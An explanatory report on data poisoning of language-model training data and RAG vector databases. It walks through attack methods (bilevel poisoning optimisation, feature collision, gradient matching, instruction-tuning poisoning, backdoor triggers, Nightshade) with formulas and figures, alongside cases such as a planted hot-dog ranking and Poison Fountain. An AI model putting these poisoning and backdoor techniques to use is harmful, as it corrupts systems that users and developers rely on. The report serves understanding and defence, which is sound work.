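# Data poisoning of training sets and vector databases: targeted and general attacks, and why their effects persist

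## What data poisoning is and the two places it strikes

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that an AI system trains on or retrieves, so that the system behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in far more outside text than either of those programs did. They take it in at two points, when a developer trains them and when they look something up to answer a question.

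A single false web page can follow both routes. In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to users who asked, according to Germain's account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

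### The training path

Suppose first that a web crawler copies Germain's page into a training set. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs the model over text mostly from the web and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. Nobody can read that much text, and the developer controls almost none of the sites it comes from.

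The adjustment relies on two quantities. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was, and for a single word it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the model gives "Germain" a probability of one in a thousand after the words "the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism is", the loss on that word is about 6.9. At a probability of one in two it would be about 0.7. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

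new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, the training program computes the gradient the same way for true and false texts and averages it over a large batch, so the false page affects the weights along with many accurate pages.

A single article about hot dogs would probably have little lasting effect on a model trained on it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability a model gives it, but that later forgetting reduces the gain. Repeating the article might not solve this problem for an attacker, since models trained on duplicated data forgot faster.

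Poison can also enter during post-training, the later and smaller stages that turn a pretrained model, which continues text, into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes behavior that earned high scores more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that developers may deliberately gather post-training data from large numbers of people, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning examples.

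Whatever the stage, the page's influence is spread across the model's weights and mixed with that of everything else in the training set, rather than stored as a page. If Germain deleted the article the next day, the model would not change.

### The retrieval path

The same page could instead go into a collection of documents that the model consults. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches passages from such a collection, then gives them to the language model along with the question. Many companies have adopted RAG because it lets a model use recent or private documents without further training.

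Before any user asks a question, a program cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model, usually a separate and smaller network, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A vector database stores the embeddings. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it too, and the database finds the passages with the nearest embeddings, a process called similarity search. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

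Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the question "which tech journalist eats the most hot dogs?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Germain's hot-dog passage, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96. A passage about newspaper staffing, at (1, 0), scores 0.8, and one about car repair, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. Top-k retrieval keeps the k best matches. With k set to 2, it adds the hot-dog and staffing passages to the prompt the model uses to write its answer.

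Poisoning a vector database does not change the model's weights. The false passage affects an answer only when a search retrieves it, but its effect can then be very strong because the model receives it as reference material. It has no effect on the answer to an unrelated question, such as one about car repair, because the search doesn't fetch it. If an administrator finds the passage and removes every copy, later searches cannot return it.

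A chatbot with web search works similarly, with a search engine in place of the private database. The hot-dog ranking almost certainly spread this way, because the chatbots' answers changed within a day and developers need weeks or months to train and release a large model. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), instead presented the episode as a case of training-data poisoning. Germain also found that some chatbots flagged the article as a possible joke. He added a line denying that it was satire, and for a while they treated it more seriously. Editing a website would not have changed the answers if they had come from the model's fixed weights.

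In other cases, it is harder to tell where the poisoning occurred. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes "bixonimania", an eye condition made up by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team. ChatGPT could then suggest it to people who described sore, itchy eyes. Such an answer looks the same whether the model learned the name during training or retrieved it just before answering. To find out which happened, an investigator has to switch off search or remove the source, then ask again.

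### Where the boundaries lie

Some sources classify the two paths separately. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as those that occur at the training stage. They also use the word for RAG stores, but they list "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a resource that the model reads while in use. The security organisation OWASP has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2026 list of top risks, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. There are good reasons to separate them, because the attacker needs different access on each path and the defender needs different tools. This report uses "poisoning" for both because the attacker does the same thing in each case, planting data and waiting for a system to use it.

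This delay also separates poisoning from attacks that only alter the input at the time of use. In an evasion attack, someone changes an image or a text slightly so that an already trained model misreads it. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions. Neither attack changes the training set or the vector database, so the system is the same for the next user. Poisoning does change them, so a user may get a bad answer to an ordinary question.

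*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it using their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training itself, for instance by changing the loss, and hands over a finished model. This gives the attacker much more power, so results from model poisoning don't necessarily apply to someone who can only publish web pages.

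### General and targeted attacks

The NIST taxonomy divides poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning degrades a model indiscriminately, on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. "Availability" comes from computer security, where it refers to whether people can use a service at all. For example, owners will turn off a spam filter that throws away enough legitimate mail. For a language model, the word suggests a crashed server more than a bad answer, so this report uses "general attack" instead. It uses "targeted attack" for both of the other classes, since each aims to change some behaviour and leave the rest looking normal. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, draws much the same contrast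 between attacks that lower overall performance and backdoors that preserve it.

Targeted attacks vary in scope. The narrowest affect one input, such as the question of who leads the hot-dog rankings. Wider ones affect every question on a topic, such as technology journalists, however the user phrases it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack, subpopulation poisoning, which affects all inputs that share certain features. A backdoor can work across subjects. The model might answer questions on cookery, law and journalism normally, but switch to the attacker's behaviour on any of them when the trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a writing style or, in images, a pattern too faint to notice.

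A topic and a trigger can overlap, because a politician's name is both a subject of conversation and a string of characters. The more important difference is who will set off the attack. Anyone who asks about the politician will encounter an attack on that topic, but a backdoor with a rare trigger can stay inactive through months of ordinary use and testing until somebody enters the trigger.

Research papers also use "targeted" in a second sense. Fendley and colleagues explain that in older work on classifiers, a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A backdoor that makes a classifier output any wrong label when the trigger appears is untargeted in that sense, but it is targeted in the sense used here because it affects only inputs that contain the trigger.

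### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted. If a tester adds a trigger to 200 prompts and the model gives the attacker's answer on 170 of them, the rate is 85%. The rate depends heavily on whether it counts single tries or several. A model that misbehaves on 30% of single tries will misbehave at least once in five independent tries about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and either figure can be reported as the success rate. Testers also need to run an unpoisoned model on the same prompts, since it may sometimes give the attacker's answer anyway. When the output is free text, testers have to decide what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues allow for a score between 0 and 1, which suits aims such as making the output more insulting.

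Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs that the attack is not meant to affect. If a model answers 912 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly before poisoning and 905 after, its clean accuracy has fallen from 91.2% to 90.5%. Few operators would notice such a small drop, which suits a targeted attacker. A general attack is meant to affect nearly all inputs, so its success is measured by how far ordinary accuracy falls. Open-ended tasks such as translation and summarising need a different measure, such as perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text.

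Poison count is the number of poisoned items, and poison rate is their share of all the data. Five hundred poisoned documents in a training set of one million make a rate of 0.05%. In a set of one billion, the same 500 make a rate of 0.00005%, though the attacker has done the same amount of work. A poison rate also needs a stated unit. If the 500 poisoned documents have 200 tokens each and the million documents average 1,000, the poison is 0.05% of the documents but only about 0.01% of the tokens.

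The overall rate is even less informative for a retrieval store. Five planted passages among a million are 0.0005% of the store, but if they rank highest for a question and the system retrieves five, they are the only passages the model receives before answering.

Persistence is how far the effect survives later training, updates or cleaning. Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate after such a change. If the 85% above fell to 60% after another round of training on clean data, the attack's persistence for that round would be 60%. A different round or defence could give another number.

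### What the attacker controls and knows

Most studies of training attacks assume that the attacker controls part of the training data and nothing else. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* lets the attacker rewrite a fixed number of examples at will, in pretraining or fine-tuning, but requires the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Some studies limit the attacker further to clean-label attacks, which can alter the examples but not their labels, as when someone submits files to a malware-scanning service that does its own labelling. A backdoor also requires the trigger to reach the model in use, whether the attacker inserts it or relies on an ordinary user to do so. To poison the data a system retrieves, the attacker needs what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to change a document or web page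 that the system will read.

How much attackers know about a system is separate from how much of it they control. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers use the white-box case to measure the worst case, so its success rates apply to a well-informed attacker. Fendley and colleagues point out that even papers that limit the attacker to planting data often assume knowledge of the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the attack in advance.

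Real attackers have sometimes managed with much less. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself from its conversations on Twitter. The users who poisoned it had no access to the system beyond sending it messages, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after its release.

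## General attacks: making the whole model worse

In a general attack, the attacker wants a model to do badly on ordinary inputs, most of which nobody has typed yet. The attacker has to choose the poison before training and can only predict what training will do with it. For this reason, researchers write the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, state it in essentially this form:

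choose D_p to maximise L(D_v, w\*), where w\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, and D_v is a set of held-out examples that the attacker uses to estimate how the model will perform in use. L(D, w) is the loss of a model with weights w on data D. The inner level, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the victim pools the clean and poisoned data and looks for the weights w\* with the lowest loss. In the outer level, the attacker chooses D_p to make those weights do as badly as possible on the held-out examples. The attacker can influence w\* only by changing D_p.

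### A worked example with an average

Suppose the model is a single number w, and its loss on a data point x is (w − x)². The mean of the data minimises the total loss, so training on 1,000 clean points at 0 gives w = 0. An attacker who adds 10 points at 100 moves the mean to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. The held-out points also lie at 0, so the loss on each of them rises from 0 to about 0.98. The attacker can do more damage with more distant points. Ten points at 10,000 would move the mean to about 99, and a single point at 100,000 would move it slightly farther.

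The defender can limit the damage by rejecting any point more than 5 away from 0. The attacker's best choice is then to put all 10 points at 5, which moves the mean to only 50/1,010, or about 0.05. In general, m poisoned points among n clean ones cannot move the mean further than m × r/(n + m), where r is the largest distance the defender accepts. To move the mean to 0.99 with this limit, the attacker would need about 247 points instead of 10.

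A cap works less well if the defender has to estimate its centre from data that already contains poison. If there are 1,000 clean points with a mean of 0, and the defender accepts anything within 5 of the overall mean, an attacker can add 300 points at 6.5. These move the mean to 1.5, exactly 5 from the poison, so the defender accepts them. With the centre fixed at 0, 300 points could move the mean only to 1.15.

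An attacker can work out by hand how poison will change an average, but testing one candidate set of poison on a deep network means training the whole network again. Improving the poison step by step also requires a gradient, which Lu and colleagues split into two factors. The first is how the held-out loss changes with the finished weights, which is easy to compute. The second is how the finished weights would change if the attacker altered one pixel of one poisoned image, for example. The exact formula for the second factor uses a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training ends at a true minimum. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training may end near a different one each time.

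### Label flipping and the attack on support vector machines

Label flipping is the general attack that takes the least effort. The attacker gives ordinary examples wrong labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail, without trying to solve the outer problem. This requires no knowledge of the model, but many of the flipped examples do little harm because the attacker has not chosen them for their effect.

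In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used an example with a flipped label only as a starting point. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. Only the examples at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary lies. This makes the inner problem manageable, because an exact formula gives how the boundary shifts when one example moves slightly, as long as the same examples still determine it.

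The attack copies an example from one class, flips its label and adds it to the SVM's training data. After training the SVM, it computes which small change to the poisoned example would most increase the loss on held-out examples, makes that change and updates the SVM. It repeats these steps until the loss stops rising noticeably. The researchers tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than flipping the label alone did. In one run, a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

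The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew every training image and had to counteract only 100 of them. Lu and colleagues kept the poison at 3% and found that the SVM attack became less effective as the number of digit images in the training set grew.

### An upper limit on the damage

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do. Their defender first removes points too far from the centre of their class, then trains an SVM on the rest.

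The argument for the limit starts from the loss on new data, which should be close to the loss on the clean training data if there is enough of it. Since no example has a negative loss, adding the losses on the accepted poison can only make the total larger. The victim chooses the weights that minimise this total, so the result cannot be worse than it would be for any other weights w that the victim might have chosen. For every w, this gives approximately:

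worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss of w + ε × highest loss of w on any point the filter accepts

ε is the number of poisoned points per clean point. The researchers search for the w that makes the right-hand side smallest by alternating between two steps: finding the acceptable point that the current w handles worst, and adjusting w to handle it better. The points they collect form an attack that they can run. If it does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, no other attack can do much more. The argument holds only if the loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley), so it does not cover deep networks. The filter must also not remove clean data that the model needs.

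With a filter that used the true class centres, two image tasks were hard to poison. When the SVM had to tell 1s from 7s, or dogs from fish, its test error was at most 4% under every attack tried, even with 30% poison. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. (These studies count poison relative to the clean data, so 30% poison is about 23% of the final training set, and 100% is half of it.)

Film reviews were much easier to poison. On the IMDB dataset, where the model judges whether a review is favourable, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, so an attacker has many ways to write a harmful example that still lies close enough to the centre to pass the filter.

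In practice, a defender has to estimate the true centres from data that may contain poison. With estimated centres, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. As with the 300 points in the average, moving the centre let the attacker add more harmful poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee that both image tasks were resistant when the poison was 5% or less.

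### What happens with neural networks

Neural networks are harder to damage. Flipped labels barely affect them. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, two networks trained on MNIST lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Their own attack approximates the difficult gradient without building the table of second derivatives, and generates the poisoned images together rather than one at a time. Against ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, it ran for 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The resulting 1,050 poisoned images, mixed with 35,000 clean ones, lowered the network's accuracy by 5.54 points. Biggio and colleagues had lowered an SVM's accuracy by at least ten points with one image, though their training set was far smaller.

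The same three researchers improved on this a year later in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They first looked for bad weights by altering a trained network directly, without poison, and then built poison that would lead training towards those weights. The table gives the accuracy lost at 3% poison, in percentage points. CNN is a small convolutional neural network, a design suited to images, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

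| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| CNN, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

The 2023 figures show that earlier attacks were far from the best possible, so the small losses in 2022 were partly due to weak methods. But the 2023 figures somewhat overstate what a real attacker could do. On MNIST, the attack could use pixel values outside the range found in real images. Restricting it to that range reduced the CNN's accuracy loss from 9.55 points to 5.87. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the design of the victim's model.

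### Why a general attack needs a sizeable share of the data

This is partly because clean data covers ordinary inputs best. An attacker who wants a digit classifier to misread 7s in general has to counteract thousands of correctly labelled 7s. A large network may also be able to memorise the mislabelled examples and still classify normal ones correctly, which would help explain why flipped labels have so little effect.

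Lu and colleagues found a mathematical reason as well. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. To make it settle at a chosen set of bad weights, the attacker needs poison that satisfies the following equation at those weights:

average clean gradient + ε × average poison gradient = 0

In the example of the average, a single distant point can have a gradient of any size, so even a tiny ε is enough. The logistic loss, common in classifiers, limits the attacker more. To hold the bad weights in place, the poison must be examples that those weights already fit, and an example that a model fits well has only a small gradient. Suppose we measure an example's pull by multiplying each weight by the slope of the loss for that weight and adding up the results. In a two-class logistic model, a poisoned example can pull towards the bad weights with a strength of at most about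 0.28, however extreme it is. If the clean examples pull the other way with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones.

For deep networks, a condition of this kind is necessary but may not be sufficient. The bad weights the researchers chose for ResNet-18 would have lowered its accuracy by 21.69 points. They estimated that reaching those weights would take 1.29 poisoned images per clean image, although they could prove only a minimum about four times lower. An attack can still do harm without reaching its target. At 3% poison, accuracy fell by 13.73 points, and raising the poison to 100% increased the drop only to 18.33 points.

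### Why ordinary testing reveals it

A general attack is designed to lower a model's accuracy on held-out data, which developers normally measure before releasing the model. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone would rarely move a score of 95% by more than half a point, so a fall of 5.54 points would be obvious. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) observes that most general attacks assume the victim trains or fine-tunes the model, mainly because a victim who received a finished model from someone else would find the damage when validating it.

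A developer can miss the damage if they have nothing to compare the test score with. Someone training on a new dataset may take 89% to be the best the task allows. If the test examples come from the same poisoned source as the training data, a bad model could also score well. And a low score does not show which items caused it. The attacker may be satisfied with the resulting delay and expense. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore compare general attacks to denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable.

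### Attempts to spoil training on code

Some owners of code datasets want their data to be useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. According to *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method for this worked only when the owner poisoned the entire dataset. If part of the data was clean, models still improved by training on it. The method also tended to break the programs, so ordinary programmers could not use them either.

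Xiao and colleagues instead insert small pieces of code that run but do not change what a program does. In tests with models of 1 billion to 7 billion weights, poisoning 10% of the examples was enough to suppress the gains from fine-tuning. This goal is easier than that of most general attacks, because the dataset's owner only needs to keep the model from improving, not make it worse. Even so, a stranger adding pages to the web almost certainly could not poison 10% of the examples, though the dataset's owner could.

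Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is an attempt by outsiders to make whole models worse, which is harder than a targeted attack. The project generates faulty code and text and asks website owners to pass it on to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the aim stated on the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told the technology news site The Register that the material includes code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

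Much of the material is faulty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked a sample by hand. They found at least one defect, such as broken logic or misuse of a real programming library, in 66.5% of 164 code samples. They also ran the code through the filters that prepare training data for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The filters examine format but do not check whether a program is correct. However, StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

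There is much less evidence that the material has spread. Zhang and colleagues searched six monthly crawls by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the project's own feed. They also checked for one independent site that was passing on the material, and it did not appear in the archive. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may have taken in more. Other people have built tools to distribute the material, including *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin that adds hidden links to internet forums. By default, the plugin also tells crawlers not to read the poisoned pages, so it should affect only those that ignore such instructions.

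None of these findings shows that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might, because small numbers of poisoned documents can change a language model's behaviour. But the experiment they cite planted a backdoor, with every poisoned document teaching the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, and nobody has tuned them against a particular model, so they resemble flipped labels more than the optimised attacks. This suggests that broad damage would take a great many such errors. Developers would probably notice the damage, since they routinely test coding models by running the programs the models write.

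## Targeted attacks: one input, one topic or one trigger

An attacker who wants to change only certain outputs has to solve a different problem from the one behind general attacks. In the same notation, it is:

choose D_p to minimise L(D_t, w\*) while keeping L(D_v, w\*) low, where w\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

D_t is the set of chosen inputs, each paired with the answer the attacker wants. Minimising L(D_t, w\*) makes those answers more likely. D_v is again a set of ordinary held-out examples, but the attacker now wants the loss on them to stay low.

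The attacker also needs the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, and the victim mostly ensures this by training on clean data. The poison only has to outweigh the clean examples that affect how the model handles the chosen inputs, and there may be few or none.

Accuracy tests are poor at detecting targeted attacks. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 test questions correctly, and an attack corrupts one more answer. If the test includes the attacked question, accuracy falls from 95% to 94.99%, a change far smaller than chance variation. If ten of the questions concern an attacked topic, the attack can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A backdoor doesn't lower it at all if no test question contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly class targeted and backdoor poisoning as violations of a system's integrity, meaning that the service still works but some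 of its outputs are wrong.

### One input: feature collision

An attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag could add a picture of the bag to the training set with the label "safe", but anyone who checks the labels could catch the false one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can get the same effect with correctly labeled images.

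The feature collision method exploits the way image classifiers work. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in the space of those features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

To make a network mistake a certain photograph of a fish, t, for a dog, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, b, and looks for a poisoned image p that minimises:

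‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f gives an image's features. The first term is small when the poisoned image has the same features as the fish, and the second is small when its pixels are close to those of the dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. The poisoned image looks like a dog, so an honest labeller marks it "dog".

The harm comes when the network trains on this correct label. Suppose images have only two features, x and y. Typical dogs lie at (−1, 0), typical fish at (1, 0), and the network calls anything with a positive x a fish. The target fish lies at (0.5, 1.9) and the poison at (0.5, 2), both on the fish side. To classify the poison as a dog, training can tilt the boundary by about 22 degrees, so that it runs along x = 0.4y. Typical dogs and fish are still classified correctly, but the target fish is now classified as a dog. An attacker can also use several poisons.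 *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates this with altered frogs that surround a target airplane in feature space, so a boundary that moves to include the frogs also includes the airplane.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They used 900 clean images of each class and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The poisoned image rotated the boundary between the classes by an average of 23 degrees. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images, including the target.

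These conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit the poisoned image without misclassifying any other training image. The attacker also knew the exact network that computed the features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable in this white-box case, but another network may compute quite different features for the same poisoned image.

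Feature collision works much less well when the victim trains every layer, because the earlier layers change until the poisoned image has the features of its own class again. The boundary then hardly moves, and the target keeps its correct label. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by blending a faint copy of the target into 50 different poisoned images, which made the target hard to separate from them. About 60% of these attacks made a small network mistake a bird for a dog. When the targets were airplanes, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on those the network had already found hard to recognise, compared with 53% on those chosen at random.

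### One input: gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed for victims who train the whole network from random starting weights. If the attacker could insert the target with the wrong label, each training step on it would make the wrong answer more likely. The attack instead uses gradient matching to make correctly labelled images produce a similar step.

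The attacker takes a network trained on clean data and computes two gradients. One is the gradient of the loss on the target with the label the attacker wants. The other is the combined gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker then makes small changes to the images to minimise:

1 − cosine(target gradient, poison gradient)

Suppose a network has two weights, the target gradient is (3, 4) and the poison gradient is (4, 3). Their cosine is 0.96. A training step moves the weights against the poison gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 3), or 0.24. This makes the wrong label for the target more likely, even though the network has never trained on the target.

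In real training, the gradients of clean images also affect each step, and the weights keep changing after the attacker has fixed the poison. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during training. In a network trained on poisoned data, the average gradient stayed aligned with the target gradient throughout training. In a network trained on clean data, the two gradients came to point in opposing directions, so ordinary training made the wrong label less likely.

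The attack worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of the images, by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness, made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimated that an earlier method, which simulates some of the victim's training steps, would have taken more than 500 days.

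On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, compared with 1.25% for feature collision. In these tests, the attacker knew the network's design but not its starting weights or the order of its training data. In a separate benchmark with smaller pixel changes, poison made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that design but 8% against the older VGG11. Making the poison with a mixture of designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

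Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The resulting model ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. So the attack has some effect on an unknown system but is much less reliable there. In all these cases the attacker also needed the exact target image before training began.

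### One topic: repeated one-sided statements

An attacker who wants to influence opinion usually can't predict the exact question users will ask, so they may try to change every answer about a person, product or political party.

Repetition can do this because a language model learns to predict words partly from how often they appear in its training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences that call a company either "reliable" or "unreliable", 500 for each. The model minimises its loss by matching these shares, so it should give each word a probability of 50%. If an attacker adds 500 sentences that say "reliable", that word's share rises to 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%. For a little-known company with only 20 sentences, evenly split, ten more would have the same effect. Real models also use the surrounding context and learn from differently worded statements, so the shift would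 not follow this arithmetic exactly. But it affects every user, even without a secret trigger, because they all receive answers from the same weights.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured a related effect with the name of a film character. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each with written instructions. The researchers trained models to judge texts from ten collections as favourable or unfavourable, or as toxic or harmless. They added 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, that paired the name with the favourable or harmless label. They then put the name into negative texts from 13 collections that the models had not trained on.

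When the poisoned examples had false labels, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. When the poison consisted only of favourable texts with correct labels, the rate was 55.6%, and it rose to 77.6% with 400 examples. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

A simple classifier shows how correct examples can have this effect and why false ones have a stronger effect. Suppose it adds up a score for each word and converts the total to the probability of a positive label. A hostile review with a total of −3 has a 5% chance of getting a positive label. If training has raised the score of the name from 0 to 5, the total becomes 2 and the chance 88%. A training text labelled "positive" raises the name's score more when the model gave that label a low probability. A text with a total of −2 raises it about seven times as much as one with a total of 2. Hostile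 texts with false labels are therefore the most effective, but even a mildly favourable text with a correct label has some effect.

These tests measured how models judge texts that mention a name, not what a chatbot tells people who ask about it. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) comes closer to testing what chatbots tell people, because it poisoned models that answer open-ended questions. Such questions have no single right answer, so an attack can change the tone or emphasis of the answers without lowering any test score. Fendley and colleagues also describe a study that used instruction data to give a model a political bias, and other researchers have manipulated models' beliefs by poisoning pretraining data.

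### One concept in an image generator

The best measurements of how many examples it takes to poison a single subject come from image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that even an enormous training set may contain little about any one thing. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the concepts counted each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. An attacker who wants to corrupt a generator's pictures of dragons therefore competes mainly with the training images of dragons and similar creatures.

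The researchers first tried wrong captions, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs, to poison updates to three existing generators. Each generator trained on 100,000 new clean images. With 750 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time, meaning that the generated image did not show the requested subject, as judged by a classifier or by people. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time, as measured by the classifier.

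Nightshade, their improved attack, needs far fewer images and keeps the captions accurate. It alters a real photograph of a dog slightly, so that the generator's image features for it resemble those of a cat, much as in feature collision. The poisoned images all pull the model towards the same typical cat, while clean pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out. The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned images and above 84% with 200. When the attacker prepared the poison with a different generator from the victim's, the success rate with 200 images was still 72–90%.

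Clean data on the subject made the attack harder. In a generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of related clean images, averaging about 2% of them. Backdoors in language models, by contrast, seem to need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents across models of different sizes.

The damage also spread to related subjects. After Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept with 200 images, requests for the most closely related concepts failed 94% of the time. Requests for distant concepts failed 5% of the time, no worse than with an unpoisoned model. A generator with a poisoned "dog" therefore fails on "puppy" and "husky" too, so users cannot avoid the problem by choosing a closely related word.

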